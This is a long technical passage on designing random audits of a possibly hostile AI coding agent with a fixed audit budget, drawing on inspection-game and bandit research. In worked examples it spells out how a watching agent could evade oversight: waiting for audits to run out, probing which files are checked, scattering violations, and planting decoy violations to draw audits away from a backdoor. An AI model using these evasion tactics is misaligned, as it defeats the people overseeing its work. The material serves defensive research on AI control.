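Bernoulli sampling audits each output with the same probability, so the number of audits varies and can exceed a fixed budget. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) extends the guarantee to samples of exactly k elements, with every set of k elements equally likely. The required sample size is on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the Littlestone dimension of the categories. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that must guess, one element at a time, whether each belongs to an unknown category from the list.

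The Littlestone dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of categories, and it can be much smaller. It is infinite for the set of categories "all numbers below x", where x can be any number between 0 and 1, which explains why the halving attack works. Alon and colleagues do not give an explicit constant in their bound, so a company cannot use it to calculate exactly how many audits it would need.

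A fixed budget gives the agent some room to distort the estimate, because the agent can see when the audits run out. If it waits for the fiftieth and last audit and then makes every remaining change harmful, about 19 harmful changes get through on average. The staff estimate a violation rate of zero, which is only about 2 percentage points too low, so the estimate can meet its accuracy guarantee even though they caught none of the violations.

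Reservoir sampling avoids this problem, but it only suits audits that can wait until the work is done. The sampler keeps the first 50 changes and then picks each later change i with probability 50/i, the same rates that the staff needed when the agent's work might stop at any moment. Each later pick replaces a random member of the sample, so at every point, all sets of 50 changes made so far are equally likely to be the sample. Reading every pick as it came would again take about 200 audits, but if the staff wait until Friday, they only have to read the 50 that remain.

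Waiting also keeps the budget from running out before the last change is submitted. Each of the 1,000 changes has a 5% chance of being in Friday's sample, whatever the agent has seen by the time it submits the change. But an agent that can watch the sample and control how much work it submits can still lower its risk. A violation that is in the sample after i changes is still there after n changes with probability i/n. If the agent sees its violation in the sample, it can therefore submit many harmless changes, and doubling the total halves its risk. The staff can prevent this by limiting the number of changes or by hiding the sample until Friday. If they hide it, the agent has nothing to react to, so it is no stronger than an oblivious adversary.

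All these methods choose elements by their position in the stream, regardless of their content. Dogariu and Yu (2023) call them "oblivious samplers" in *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning*, where "oblivious" describes the sampler, not the adversary.

### New draws and reused secrets

Woodruff and Zhou include the sampling bounds in their 2026 survey of algorithms for data streams, and show that some other randomised methods do much worse against adversaries that react. One is the AMS sketch, which estimates the squared length of a long list of numbers (the sum of their squares). It draws a hidden set of random plus and minus signs once and uses them for the whole stream. An adversary that sees the estimates can change one number at a time and keep only the changes that raise the estimate sharply. For a list of n numbers, this can make the estimate too high by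 a factor that grows like the square root of n. Sampling is less vulnerable because it makes a new random draw for each element.

An auditor who reuses a secret runs a similar risk. Suppose the staff choose 5% of the company's files at random, keep the list secret, and read every change to those files. An oblivious agent with one violation has a 5% chance of being caught, the same as with other random checks at that rate. But an agent that can see which changes the staff read can test a file by making a harmless change to it. If nobody reads the change, the file is not on the list, and the agent can put its violation there. If the staff instead choose at random, separately for each change, whether to read it, the agent can't learn from the harmless change whether they will read its next change to that file.

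## How much does an adversary gain by watching past audits?

If the software company's staff spread their 50 audits at random over 1,000 changes, an agent that has to commit one violation gains nothing by watching the audits. An agent that is free to stay honest can gain a lot by waiting until the staff run out of audits, and committing no violation that week if they never do. The staff can limit this gain by holding back part of their budget, and game theorists have worked out how much.

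The problem dates from the Cold War. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests under a test ban. The other side can count the inspector's visits. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce a random method in advance. Von Stengel later allowed several violations with different rewards.

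### Two outputs and one audit

The agent again gains 1 if the auditor misses a violation and loses the penalty factor f if the auditor catches it. It gets 0 for honesty, and the auditor's payoff is always the negative of the agent's. This example has two outputs, one audit and f = 1. The agent plans at most one violation, and it knows whether the auditor inspected the first output before it submits the second.

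Let p be the probability that the auditor inspects the first output. The agent has two plans to compare:

- If it commits the violation in the first output, it loses 1 with probability p and gains 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is 1 − 2p.
- If it waits, the audit is gone with probability p, and the agent can then safely gain 1. Otherwise the auditor is certain to inspect the second output, so the agent stays honest and gets 0. Its average payoff is p.

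If the auditor tosses a coin, so that p = 1/2, the agent earns nothing on average by violating at once but 1/2 by waiting. With p = 1/3, the agent averages 1/3 with either plan. A higher p increases what the agent earns by waiting, and a lower p increases what it earns by violating at once, so the auditor cannot hold the agent's average gain below 1/3.

The agent can also guarantee itself 1/3. It violates in the first output with probability 1/3, and otherwise waits to see whether the auditor has used the audit. If the auditor inspects the first output, the agent averages (1/3)(−1) + (2/3)(1) = 1/3. If the auditor does not, it averages (1/3)(1) + (2/3)(0), which is also 1/3.

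An oblivious agent has an expected gain of zero in this game, because if the auditor tosses a coin, the agent is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from a violation in either output. Watching the first audit is therefore worth 1/3 to the agent if the auditor plans for it, and 1/2 if the auditor keeps tossing a coin.

### The game at each step

For longer sequences, let v(T, B) be the agent's average payoff when T outputs and B audits remain and both sides play optimally. An agent that still has its one violation to commit faces these payoffs at the next output:

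| | Agent stays honest | Agent commits the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor inspects | v(T−1, B−1) | −f |
| Auditor does not inspect | v(T−1, B) | 1 |

After an honest output, the game continues with one fewer output, and with one fewer audit if the auditor inspected that output. A violation ends the game, because the agent plans only one and the auditor either catches it or misses it. If no audits remain, the agent is certain to gain from a violation, so v(T, 0) = 1. If the auditor can inspect every remaining output, the agent stays honest, so v(T, B) = 0 whenever B is at least T.

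In between, the auditor chooses p so that both columns give the agent the same average:

p · v(T−1, B−1) + (1 − p) · v(T−1, B) = 1 − (1 + f)p

For three outputs, one audit and f = 1, the left side is p + (1 − p)/3 and the right side is 1 − 2p. This gives p = 1/4 and a payoff of 1/2 for the agent. The auditor could continue in this way to any length, but there is also a direct formula. Define

s(T, B) = the sum, for i from 0 to B, of C(T, i) · f^(B−i)

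where C(T, i) is again the number of ways to choose i things from T. Then, for f of zero or more,

v(T, B) = C(T−1, B) / s(T, B)

p = s(T−1, B−1) / s(T, B)

With two outputs, one audit and f = 1, s(2, 1) = 1 + 2 = 3 and both formulas give 1/3.

Von Stengel proves a more general version by induction, using the fact that s satisfies the same rule as Pascal's triangle, s(T, B) = s(T−1, B−1) + s(T−1, B). If the formula holds for T − 1 outputs, the agent's average payoff from honesty is [C(T−2, B−1) + C(T−2, B)] / s(T, B). The numerator equals C(T−1, B), again by Pascal's rule, which gives the formula for T outputs. A similar calculation shows that a violation gives the same payoff.

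When the auditor can make only one audit, the solution is to give every output the same chance of being audited except the last, whose chance is 1 + f times as large. With ten outputs and f = 1, each of the first nine has a 1 in 11 chance of being audited and the last has a 2 in 11 chance.

The agent's payoff, v(T, B), is also the probability that the auditor runs out of audits before the last output. While the auditor still has to choose which outputs to inspect, the agent does equally well by staying honest or committing a violation, so it loses nothing by staying honest until the audits are gone. With this strategy, it gains 1 if the audits run out before the last output and 0 otherwise.

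### What watching is worth

The oblivious version is easier to solve. Suppose the auditor inspects output t with probability x_t. A violation there earns the agent

(1 − x_t) − f · x_t = 1 − (1 + f) x_t

on average, so the agent picks the output with the smallest x_t. As with purely random checks, the auditor does best by setting every x_t to B/T. An agent that would lose on average simply stays honest. The oblivious value is therefore

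max(0, 1 − (1 + f)B/T)

The table compares the agent's average payoffs for ten outputs and f = 1. "Equal chances" means the auditor picks every set of B outputs with the same probability.

| Audits | Oblivious agent, equal chances | Adaptive agent, best policy | Adaptive agent, equal chances | Chance of inspecting the first output under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.900 | 9.1% |
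| 2 | 0.600 | 0.643 | 0.800 | 17.9% |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.477 | 0.700 | 26.1% |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.326 | 0.600 | 33.7% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.500 | 40.1% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.400 | 45.0% |
| 8 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.200 | 49.6% |

Five audits are enough to eliminate an oblivious agent's profit. An adaptive agent still makes 0.197 against the best policy, and 0.5 against an auditor who is equally likely to audit each output.

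The equal-chances column is 1 − B/T for every penalty. The agent waits for the last output and violates only if no audits are left, which happens with probability 1 − B/T. The auditor never catches it, so a heavier penalty makes no difference.

If f = 0, the agent gains nothing by watching. The sum s(T, B) reduces to C(T, B), so the adaptive value is C(T−1, B)/C(T, B) = 1 − B/T, the same as the oblivious value. When every set of B outputs is equally likely to be audited, the next output's chance of an audit rises after a skipped output and falls after an audited one, but its average stays at B/T, so waiting doesn't change the agent's expected chance of getting caught. When f is above zero, waiting still doesn't improve the agent's average odds, but the agent can see how its odds have changed and stay honest if they are bad. Being able to back out helps only if getting caught is worse for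 the agent than staying honest.

Ferguson and Melolidakis (1998), in *On the inspection game*, trace this coincidence to a result David Gale published in 1957. In a family of games that includes the f = 0 case, the players can ignore everything they learn during the game.

### How much budget to hold back

The best policy audits early outputs with a probability below B/T and saves more of the budget for later ones. With five audits for ten outputs, the chance of auditing the first output falls from 50% to 40%, which reduces the risk of running out of audits too early from 50% to about 20%.

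For the software company, with its 1,000 changes and 50 audits, the benefit depends heavily on the penalty. At f = 19, the agent loses 19 times as much from a caught violation as it gains from a missed one, so a 5% chance of an audit is just enough to cancel its expected profit. The formulas give these average payoffs for the agent:

| | f = 1 | f = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't see the audits, and the staff use equal chances | 0.900 | 0 |
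| The agent can see the audits, and the staff use the best policy | 0.900 | 0.10 |
| The agent can see the audits, and the staff use equal chances | 0.950 | 0.95 |

At f = 1, the staff can do little against a single violation whether or not the agent sees the audits, and watching a well-planned policy adds only about 0.0001 to the agent's payoff. At f = 19, giving every change an equal chance of an audit would completely deter an agent that can't see the audits, but an agent that can see them would still get 95% of the reward. The best policy reduces this to about 10%. It lowers the first change's chance of an audit only from 5% to about 4.5% and keeps the saved audits for later in the week, when the last change has about a 90% chance of an audit.

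Under this policy, the first change is slightly less likely to be audited, so even an oblivious agent can gain 0.10 by putting its violation there. If the staff can hide which changes they read until the week is over, they should do so and give every change an equal chance of being read. They should hold back only when the agent is bound to notice the audits, as with review comments on its own code.

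The staff also need a rough idea of f. If they plan for f = 1 when the true value is 19, they have a 90% chance of running out of budget too early, and the agent can collect its full gain each time they do. f is hard to estimate for a hostile AI system because it depends on the system's goals and on how the company would respond to catching it.

### Several violations

Von Stengel lets the agent plan up to k violations. The game ends when the auditor catches one, but the agent keeps what it gained before that. If every missed violation gains 1, the agent's average payoff is

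[C(T, B+1) − C(T−k, B+1)] / s(T, B)

With ten outputs, two audits and f = 1, an agent gains 0.64 on average if it plans one violation, 1.14 if it plans two, 1.52 if it plans three, and 2.14 if it plans eight, the most it can get away with. Each further violation adds less because an agent that is caught can gain nothing more from the rest of the sequence.

The auditor's best policy doesn't depend on k, the number of violations the agent plans. The auditor inspects the first output with probability 10/56, or about 18%, whether k is one or eight. So in this game it doesn't matter that the auditor never learns which violations it missed.

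This result requires the penalty for each violation to be a fixed multiple of that violation's reward, and von Stengel proves that no other kind of penalty will do. To see why, suppose two outputs and one audit remain, the next violation would gain r, and a catch would cost c. The agent is indifferent when r − p(r + c) = pr, so the auditor should inspect with probability

p = r / (2r + c)

If c = fr, then p = 1/(2 + f) for every violation. But suppose an agent needs two changes to build a backdoor into the company's servers. The first gains it only 1, the second completes the backdoor and gains it 10, and being caught making either change costs it 1. The staff should inspect with probability 1/3 if the first change is still missing and 10/21 (about 48%) if it is already in place, but they can't tell which is the case.

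Proportional penalties seem doubtful for an AI agent. If the company would shut the agent down after any violation, the agent loses about as much from a small violation as from a large one. Von Stengel leaves open how to solve the game when the inspector's best choice depends on violations it can't see.

### When the game goes on after a catch

Holding back can also be a mistake. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a factory owner with truckloads of toxic waste. The owner can dispose of each load legally at a cost of q, or dump one load a day in the river for free but pay 1 each time the inspector is watching. Being caught does not end the game, and any loads still at the factory at the end must be disposed of legally.

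If the owner has at least one load for every day, the inspector's best policy is to watch the river with probability q each day until the inspections are used up. With q = 1/2, 20 days and a single inspection, the inspector has a 50% chance of using it on the first day. The inspector has no reason to save it, because the owner loses a chance to dump on each day spent waiting. An owner with only one load, by contrast, could hold it for a safer day.

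Inspecting early gains the inspector little in this example, though. The best policy costs the owner almost exactly 1 on average. If the inspector instead picked one of the 20 days uniformly at random, the owner would pay 0.975, and could save money only by staying honest on the last day if the inspection was still unused.

An auditor should keep some audits in reserve when an agent wants to commit one serious violation and can choose when to do it. Reserving audits helps much less when every output is a separate chance to cheat, as when a company bills customers for work it didn't do.

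### The gain from announcing the policy

In the games so far, the auditor loses whatever the agent gains. But a caught violation may be bad for both. A company that finds a planted flaw has stopped the damage, but it has learned that its agent is hostile and that its safeguards did not deter the agent. Von Stengel sets the auditor's loss at 0 for honest work, 1 for a missed violation, and *a* for a caught one, where *a* is between 0 and 1.

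This example again has two outputs and one audit, with f = 1 and a = 1/2. If the auditor and the agent choose simultaneously, the agent commits its violation in the first output with probability 2/3. If that probability were any lower, the auditor would prefer to save the audit for the second output. The auditor loses 2/3 on average.

The auditor can do better by announcing that it will inspect the first output with probability 1/3 and using a random device that the agent can verify. The agent is then indifferent between violating on the first output and staying honest, so the auditor can make it prefer honesty by raising the probability very slightly. The agent stays honest until the audit is used up, which happens after the first output with probability 1/3, and then commits its violation. The auditor's loss falls from 2/3 to 1/3, while the agent's average payoff stays at 1/3.

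The benefit can be much larger. With ten outputs, five audits and the same f and a, announcing the policy reduces the auditor's average loss from 0.73 to 0.20. Maschler justifies the unequal roles by arguing that the inspected side has already promised to behave, so it can't openly threaten to break its word. In the audit games of Blocki and colleagues, the auditor makes the same commitment, but also chooses among many targets and sets the punishment.

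If the agent responds as the theory predicts, an auditor who announces this policy will never catch a violation, because the agent would violate only after the audits had run out. A clean record is therefore no evidence that the agent is harmless.

### When the damage lasts until somebody finds it

Some violations keep doing harm. A backdoor in the company's servers might leak data every day until the next full security review, which would find it no matter when the agent planted it. For such violations, the auditor wants to shorten the delay between the violation and the next review.

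In *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), a nuclear plant operator starts one violation at some point in the year. The inspector makes k surprise visits, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year finds anything they missed. The operator wants the longest possible delay before an inspection finds the violation, and the inspector wants the shortest. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) had already solved the general problem for any number of inspections that the other side can't see.

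If the inspector always makes one visit in the middle of the year, the operator can start right after it and go undetected for half a year. A random visit reduces the average delay before detection to 1/e of the year, or about 37%. The inspector draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and visits when a fraction 1 − e^(−U) of the year has passed. The visit never comes after the first 63% of the year, because an operator who waited that long would face the final inspection soon anyway. The delay averages 1/e for an operator who starts on the first day and is always 1/e for one who starts at the 63% mark.

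With two visits, the inspector still draws only one random number, which fixes both dates. The first visit falls before the beginning of June and the second between then and mid-October. The later the first visit, the later the second. As the number of visits k grows, the average delay quickly approaches 1/(2k + 2/3) of the year.

If the operator can see the visits, the inspector can't achieve an average delay below 1/(k + 1) of the year. The operator can choose at random, with equal chances, whether to start on the first day or immediately after one of the k visits. The visits divide the year into k + 1 gaps, and each gap is equally likely to be the delay. Since the gaps always add up to one year, their average is 1/(k + 1) wherever the inspector puts the visits. Evenly spaced visits guarantee that the delay is never longer than this, so the inspector may as well publish the dates. Here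 are the average delays when both sides play optimally:

| Visits per year | Operator can't see them | Operator can see them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 days | 183 days |
| 2 | 78 days | 122 days |
| 3 | 55 days | 91 days |
| 10 | 18 days | 33 days |

So a company that reviews its servers three times a year would gain more from hiding those reviews than from adding a fourth that the agent can see, which would only reduce the delay to 73 days. With many reviews, secrecy cuts the delay almost in half. These figures assume that the violation will happen at some point, so they measure how much the reviews limit the damage, not whether they deter the violation.

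In practice, an inspector may be able to visit only on certain dates. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, calculates the effect for one hidden visit. With three possible dates, evenly spaced through the year, the average delay is 167 days. With seven dates it is 150 days, and with 100 dates it is 135 days, nearly as short as if the inspector could visit at any time.

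A false alarm can reveal a hidden inspection. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) studies an operator who learns of the year's only visit if the inspector wrongly raises an alarm, and who can then start the violation at once. If the inspection never misses a real violation, a 10% false-alarm rate increases the average detection delay only from 36.8% to 37.6% of the year. At a rate of 100%, the operator always learns of the visit and the delay is half a year, the same as for a visible inspection.

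Predictable inspections can also be better when they are meant to keep someone working. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) consider an employer who pays for each inspection and fires a worker found shirking. Periodic inspections are best if the worker's effort mainly brings breakthroughs sooner, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns.

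## How far can an online auditor fall behind one who knows the future?

In the inspection games, the auditor holds audits back because the agent may be waiting for the budget to run out. An auditor may also need to hold them back because it doesn't know how harmful later outputs will be. It may use up its budget before the worst outputs arrive, or save audits for harmful outputs that never come. This dilemma arises even against an oblivious adversary, which doesn't watch the audits, and even when nobody is hostile.

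### Auditing as a bandit problem

Computer scientists study this dilemma in a model called bandits with knapsacks. The bandits are slot machines, also called arms. In each round, the player pulls one arm and learns only what that arm pays. The knapsack is a limited stock of some resource, which the pulls use up. In *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018) studied the version in which an adversary decides, before the first round, what each arm will pay and how much of the resource it will use in every round.

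Auditing needs only two arms, "audit" and "skip". Pulling the "audit" arm uses one unit of budget and gives a reward between 0 and 1, equal to the harm the audit catches. Pulling "skip" uses no budget and gives no reward. Immorlica and colleagues prove their main lower bounds with these two arms, so the bounds apply directly to auditing.

The usual benchmark for these guarantees is an auditor that knows the whole sequence of outputs in advance but must pick one audit probability, apply it to every output, and stop when the budget is gone. It is therefore weaker than a clairvoyant auditor without these restrictions. The online auditor's ratio is the harm caught at the best fixed probability divided by the harm the online auditor catches on average.

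### Spend or save

Suppose the software company can read 500 of its 1,000 changes. Each of the first 500 changes does harm of 1/2. The other 500 either all do harm of 1 or all do no harm, and the staff cannot tell which until they reach those changes.

If the later changes are harmless, the best fixed rate is 100%, which uses the whole budget on the first half and catches 250 units of harm. If they are harmful, the best fixed rate is 50%, which puts 250 audits in each half and catches 125 + 250 = 375 units.

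Let x be the average number of audits the staff make in the first half. The two cases look identical until the halfway point, so x must be the same in both. The staff catch x/2 if the later changes are harmless, and at most x/2 + (500 − x) = 500 − x/2 if they are harmful.

| Audits in the first half | Harm caught if the rest is harmless | Ratio | Harm caught if the rest is harmful | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
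| 500 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 200 | 1.25 | 300 | 1.25 |
| 250 | 125 | 2 | 375 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 500 | 0.75 |

The best compromise is x = 400 early audits, or 2T/5, which gives a ratio of 5/4 in both cases. A larger or smaller x makes one of the ratios worse. Randomizing can't improve on this, because x is already an average over the auditor's random choices.

Whatever x the staff choose, the larger of the two regrets is at least 62.5. This is a sixteenth of the horizon, and the fraction stays the same for longer horizons. An auditor therefore can't guarantee regret that becomes negligible relative to T as T grows, which is why Immorlica and colleagues use a ratio instead.

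The argument holds even if the staff see the exact harm of each change before deciding whether to audit it, because they must still choose x without knowing about the second half. Neither a perfect suspicion score nor any rule that audits a change when its score passes a threshold would remove this dilemma.

Waiting until Friday evening solves the problem, because the staff can then read one of the later changes first. If it is harmful, they use the rest of the budget on the second half, and if it is clean, they go back to the first half, so they waste at most one audit.

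### More phases, a larger gap

With more than two phases, the auditor has to hedge against more possible endings. Suppose the sequence has n = T/B phases of B outputs each. Each output in phase j does harm of j/n up to and including some phase m, which the auditor doesn't know, and outputs after phase m do no harm.

If the harm stops after phase m, the best fixed rate is 1/m. It makes B/m audits in each of the m phases and catches B(m + 1)/(2n) in total. Now let a_j be the average number of audits that the real auditor makes in phase j. To keep its ratio at c or better wherever the harm stops, it needs, for every m,

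a_1 + 2a_2 + … + m·a_m ≥ B(m + 1)/(2c)

For m = 1 this means a_1 ≥ B/c. Each further phase raises the right-hand side by B/(2c). An audit counts for more in later phases, so the cheapest plan does no more than it must in each phase, which makes a_j = B/(2cj) from the second phase on. Write H_n for the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The plan then uses (B/c)(1 + H_n)/2 audits. Since the auditor has only B,

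c ≥ (1 + H_n)/2

For n = 2 this is 5/4 again. Immorlica and colleagues state the slightly weaker bound H_n/2, which is about 2.6 when T/B is 100. They also subtract an error term, because an auditor whose average use equals the budget will sometimes run out early. This term vanishes for large budgets, but for a budget of 50 it is as big as the bound.

The gap widens slowly because the harmonic number grows like the natural logarithm. Like the 5/4 bound, this bound holds even if the auditor sees each output's harm before choosing.

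### A schedule that comes close

The staff had a similar problem when the agent might stop working at any moment. If they had read the first 50 changes, and each later change t with probability 50/t, they would have used four times their budget.

Dividing all these probabilities by four brings the plan within budget. The staff read each of the first 50 changes with probability 25%, and each later change t with probability 12.5/t. On average they catch at least a quarter of the harm that any fixed rate would catch.

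An auditor who uses a fixed rate is never more likely to read a later change than an earlier one, because it may have run out of budget by then. Its chances of reading each of the first t changes add up to at most 50, so its chance of reading change t is at most 50/t. The schedule gives every change at least a quarter of that chance. For other budgets and horizons, the same argument gives a ratio of 1 + ln(T/B).

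| T/B | No auditor can guarantee a ratio below | The schedule guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 7.9 |

The middle column leaves out the error term. If the staff drew independently for each change, they would stay within the budget only on average, but they can link the draws by using one random number U between 0 and 1. They keep a running total of the probabilities and read a change whenever the total passes U, U + 1, U + 2 and so on. Each change is still read with its own probability, and the staff never read more than 50.

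### Putting a price on the budget

This schedule ignores what the audits find and assumes there is only one kind of audit. A company might instead choose between a quick read and a full security review, which use different amounts of staff and computing time. Immorlica and colleagues designed an algorithm called LagrangeBwK for such problems.

LagrangeBwK runs two learning algorithms. In each round, the first chooses an arm and the second chooses a resource. The first algorithm's payoff is the harm caught minus a penalty for using that resource. The second aims to minimize this payoff, so it learns to choose whichever resource is running out fastest. With a single budget, there is only one resource to choose, so every audit carries a fixed penalty.

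The price matters a great deal. Suppose the best fixed rate would catch total harm G, and set the price of an audit at G/(2B), half of what that benchmark catches per audit. There are two ways the week can end:

- The auditor runs out of budget. It could have earned zero by skipping everything, and a good learning algorithm does about as well as that, so the harm it caught roughly covers what it paid. It paid G/(2B) for each of B audits, so it caught about G/2 or more.
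- The auditor has budget left. It then did about as well as the best fixed rate would have done at the same price. That benchmark catches G and pays at most G/2, so the auditor again caught about G/2 or more.

The auditor doesn't know G in advance, so the algorithm guesses it by picking a random value between √T and T that is equally likely to fall in each doubling. There are on the order of log T doublings, and only one or two are close to the true value, so the ratio includes a logarithm. For one budget, the guarantee is a ratio of ln T, after subtracting an error for the time spent learning.

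A bad guess can still make the auditor do badly in a particular week. Immorlica and colleagues therefore give a more complicated version that revises its guess as harm accumulates, restarting the learning algorithms when the old guess becomes too small. This version achieves a logarithmic ratio with high probability, not just on average.

The learning error grows like √T, so the guarantee is useful only if the budget is larger than roughly √T. With 10,000 outputs and 50 audits, the error exceeds 100 units of harm, but the auditor could catch at most 50. The fixed schedule has no learning error, so it is the better choice when there is only one kind of audit.

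Later work improved the ratio in special cases. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer, 2022) proves a constant ratio when the budget B is a fixed share of the number of outputs T. If each audit uses one unit of budget, that constant is T/B. At an audit rate of 5% it is 20, which is smaller than ln T only when there are more than about 485 million outputs.

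Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Approximately Stationary Bandits with Knapsacks*, assume that an arm's expected payoff never falls below a fraction σ of its highest value. For unit-cost audits, their algorithm then catches at least a share B/T + σ(1 − B/T) of the harm the benchmark catches over long horizons, even against an adaptive adversary. At a 5% audit rate, the ratio of the benchmark's catch to the algorithm's guaranteed catch is 1.9 for σ = 1/2 and 6.9 for σ = 1/10. A model whose mistakes are unintentional might well be that steady. A hostile agent can stop doing harm at any time, so σ is zero and the ratio is again 20.

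### Against a clairvoyant auditor

All these ratios use the best fixed rate as the benchmark, and even that rate can miss most of the harm. Suppose an agent scatters 50 violations, each with a harm of 1, at random among 10,000 outputs, and the staff can audit 50 outputs. Any fixed rate that uses the whole budget catches 0.25 violations on average, and so do staff who choose their 50 at random. Their ratio is a perfect 1, even though they miss more than 99% of the harm on average.

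A clairvoyant auditor would catch all 50, which makes the ratio 50/0.25 = 200. The staff cannot improve on this. Whatever they have found so far, the outputs they haven't read are all equally likely to be violations, so any way of choosing 50 outputs catches B²/T = 0.25 on average. The clairvoyant auditor catches B, and the ratio is

B / (B²/T) = T/B

Random checks achieve this ratio in the worst case, because they catch a share B/T of whatever harm there is. So when harm is invisible until an audit, T/B is the best ratio anyone can guarantee relative to an auditor who knows the future.

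The auditor can do better if the violations are clustered. Immorlica and colleagues divide a sequence of T outputs into T/B stretches of B outputs, where B is the number of audits, and make every output in one randomly chosen stretch a violation. With 10,000 outputs and 50 audits, there are 200 stretches of 50. The auditor should read the first output of a stretch and skip to the next stretch if it is clean. Once it finds a violation, it knows where the others are and can spend the rest of its budget on them.

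The auditor catches 50 violations if the first probe succeeds, 49 if the second does, and so on. Each probe has a 1 in 200 chance of being the successful one, so the average catch is (50 + 49 + … + 1)/200, or about 6.4. That is 25 times what random checks would catch, but an auditor who knows the future would catch all 50, which is 7.8 times as many. Immorlica and colleagues prove a simpler, looser lower bound on this ratio of T/B², which is 4 here and applies to budgets of up to √T.

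These two patterns suggest that a hostile agent should scatter its violations. Bunched violations are more likely to come from an accident, such as a misleading instruction that affects a whole afternoon's work. It makes sense for staff to check the work around any violation they find. If the violations are randomly scattered, this catches as many on average as auditing elsewhere. But an agent that expects this could plant a minor violation to draw their remaining audits to a harmless part of its work.

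Unlike the 5/4 and logarithmic bounds, T/B and T/B² depend on the auditor seeing harm only in the outputs it audits. If it could see each output's harm before deciding whether to audit it, it could achieve a ratio of order log T even against a clairvoyant auditor, as Celli and colleagues note. It would still face the spend-or-save dilemma, but that accounts for a factor of a few. Most of the factor of 200 comes from not knowing which outputs are harmful.

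Immorlica and colleagues also consider a benchmark that pulls the same arm in every round. For an auditor with two arms, that means reading the first B outputs or reading none. If the agent behaves well for the first B outputs, this benchmark scores zero, so matching it would be worthless.

### Benchmarks that spend evenly

Another way to avoid the spend-or-save dilemma is to exclude benchmarks that spend their budget very unevenly. In the 5/4 example, the fixed rate of 100% uses its whole budget in the first half. Regret can become small again if it isn't measured against that benchmark.

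Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints*, work out how unevenly a benchmark may use its budget. They compare the budget it has used at each moment with what it would have used at an even pace, and add up the differences. For example, moving one audit by ten outputs adds ten to this sum. If the sum grows more slowly than T², their algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T. For the 100% rate, the sum is T²/8, which is too large for this guarantee.

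One natural benchmark divides the sequence into windows of w outputs and chooses the best audit rate for each window in hindsight, using only that window's share of the budget. Like a real auditor, the algorithm learns only what its audits reveal. Its regret against this benchmark is about T/√w + √(wT), ignoring constants and logarithms, and no algorithm can do substantially better.

This result also gives no useful guarantee for the company with 10,000 outputs and 50 audits. Windows of 100 outputs make the formula smallest, but it still allows a regret of up to 2,000, forty times the most violations that 50 audits could catch. Even with a million outputs, the formula falls below the budget only if the staff can make more than 63,000 audits.

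A company could instead fix a spending plan in advance, such as ten audits a day, so that the auditor doesn't have to learn when to spend and when to save. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an auditor with a plan can have regret on the order of √T against others who follow the same plan. This requires that the budget be a fixed share of the horizon and that the plan never allot too little to any output. An auditor can meet this guarantee even with a bad plan, because it is compared only with others who follow that plan.

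Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, replace the sum of differences with the largest single difference D, and prove that regret of order D + √T is the best possible for a given number of benchmark strategies. Their algorithm has to learn the truth about every output afterwards, which an auditor doesn't. They also show how much it helps to see harm in advance when the auditor wants to match the better of two strategies, reading all the odd-numbered outputs or all the even-numbered ones. The auditor's regret grows like √T if it has to decide before seeing each output's harm, but stays below a constant, however long the sequence is, if it sees the harm first and may split an audit into fractions.

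### When one violation is a disaster

An auditor who fears a single catastrophic output should be careful with all these ratios. The schedule that did well against fixed rates gets its good ratio by reading early changes more often, which leaves later ones exposed. Here it is beside purely random checks, for 1,000 changes and 50 audits:

| | Random checks | The schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Worst ratio against the best fixed rate | 20 | 4 |
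| Worst ratio against a clairvoyant auditor | 20 | 80 |
| Chance of catching one violation in the last change | 5% | 1.25% |

The schedule is five times better than random checks by the usual measure in the bandit literature, but four times worse against an agent that knows the method and needs only one violation. Random checks are therefore the better choice if the company mainly fears one planted flaw and knows how many changes to expect.

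Many small violations can also make the ratio look good even when the auditor usually misses a large one. Suppose one change does harm of 1 and the other 999 do harm of 0.01 each. A clairvoyant auditor with 50 audits catches harm of 1.49. The same number of random checks catches about 0.55 on average, almost all of it from minor violations. The ratio is 2.7, far better than 20, but the staff still miss the large violation 95% of the time.

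The learning algorithms offer even less protection. Their guarantees allow an error that grows like √T, and a single output can do harm of at most 1, so an auditor could miss the one disaster every time and still satisfy the theorem.

Even a ratio against a clairvoyant auditor is an average. For 1,000 changes, reading every twentieth from a random start and reading 50 chosen completely at random both have a ratio of 20. But only the first method lets an agent space 50 violations so that the auditor usually misses all of them.

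## When do suspicion scores improve on random checks?

An auditor who can't tell outputs apart can't guarantee a ratio below T/B against a clairvoyant auditor. For the software company, T/B is 20. Suppose an automated monitor gives every change a suspicion score before the staff decide whether to read it. Accurate scores let the staff guarantee a much lower ratio, but if the agent can influence the scores, relying on them can be worse than choosing changes at random.

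Staff who audit on Friday evening can sort the week's changes by score and read the top 50, but those who must decide as changes arrive need a rule for how high a score must be before they read a change.

### A bar that rises as the budget shrinks

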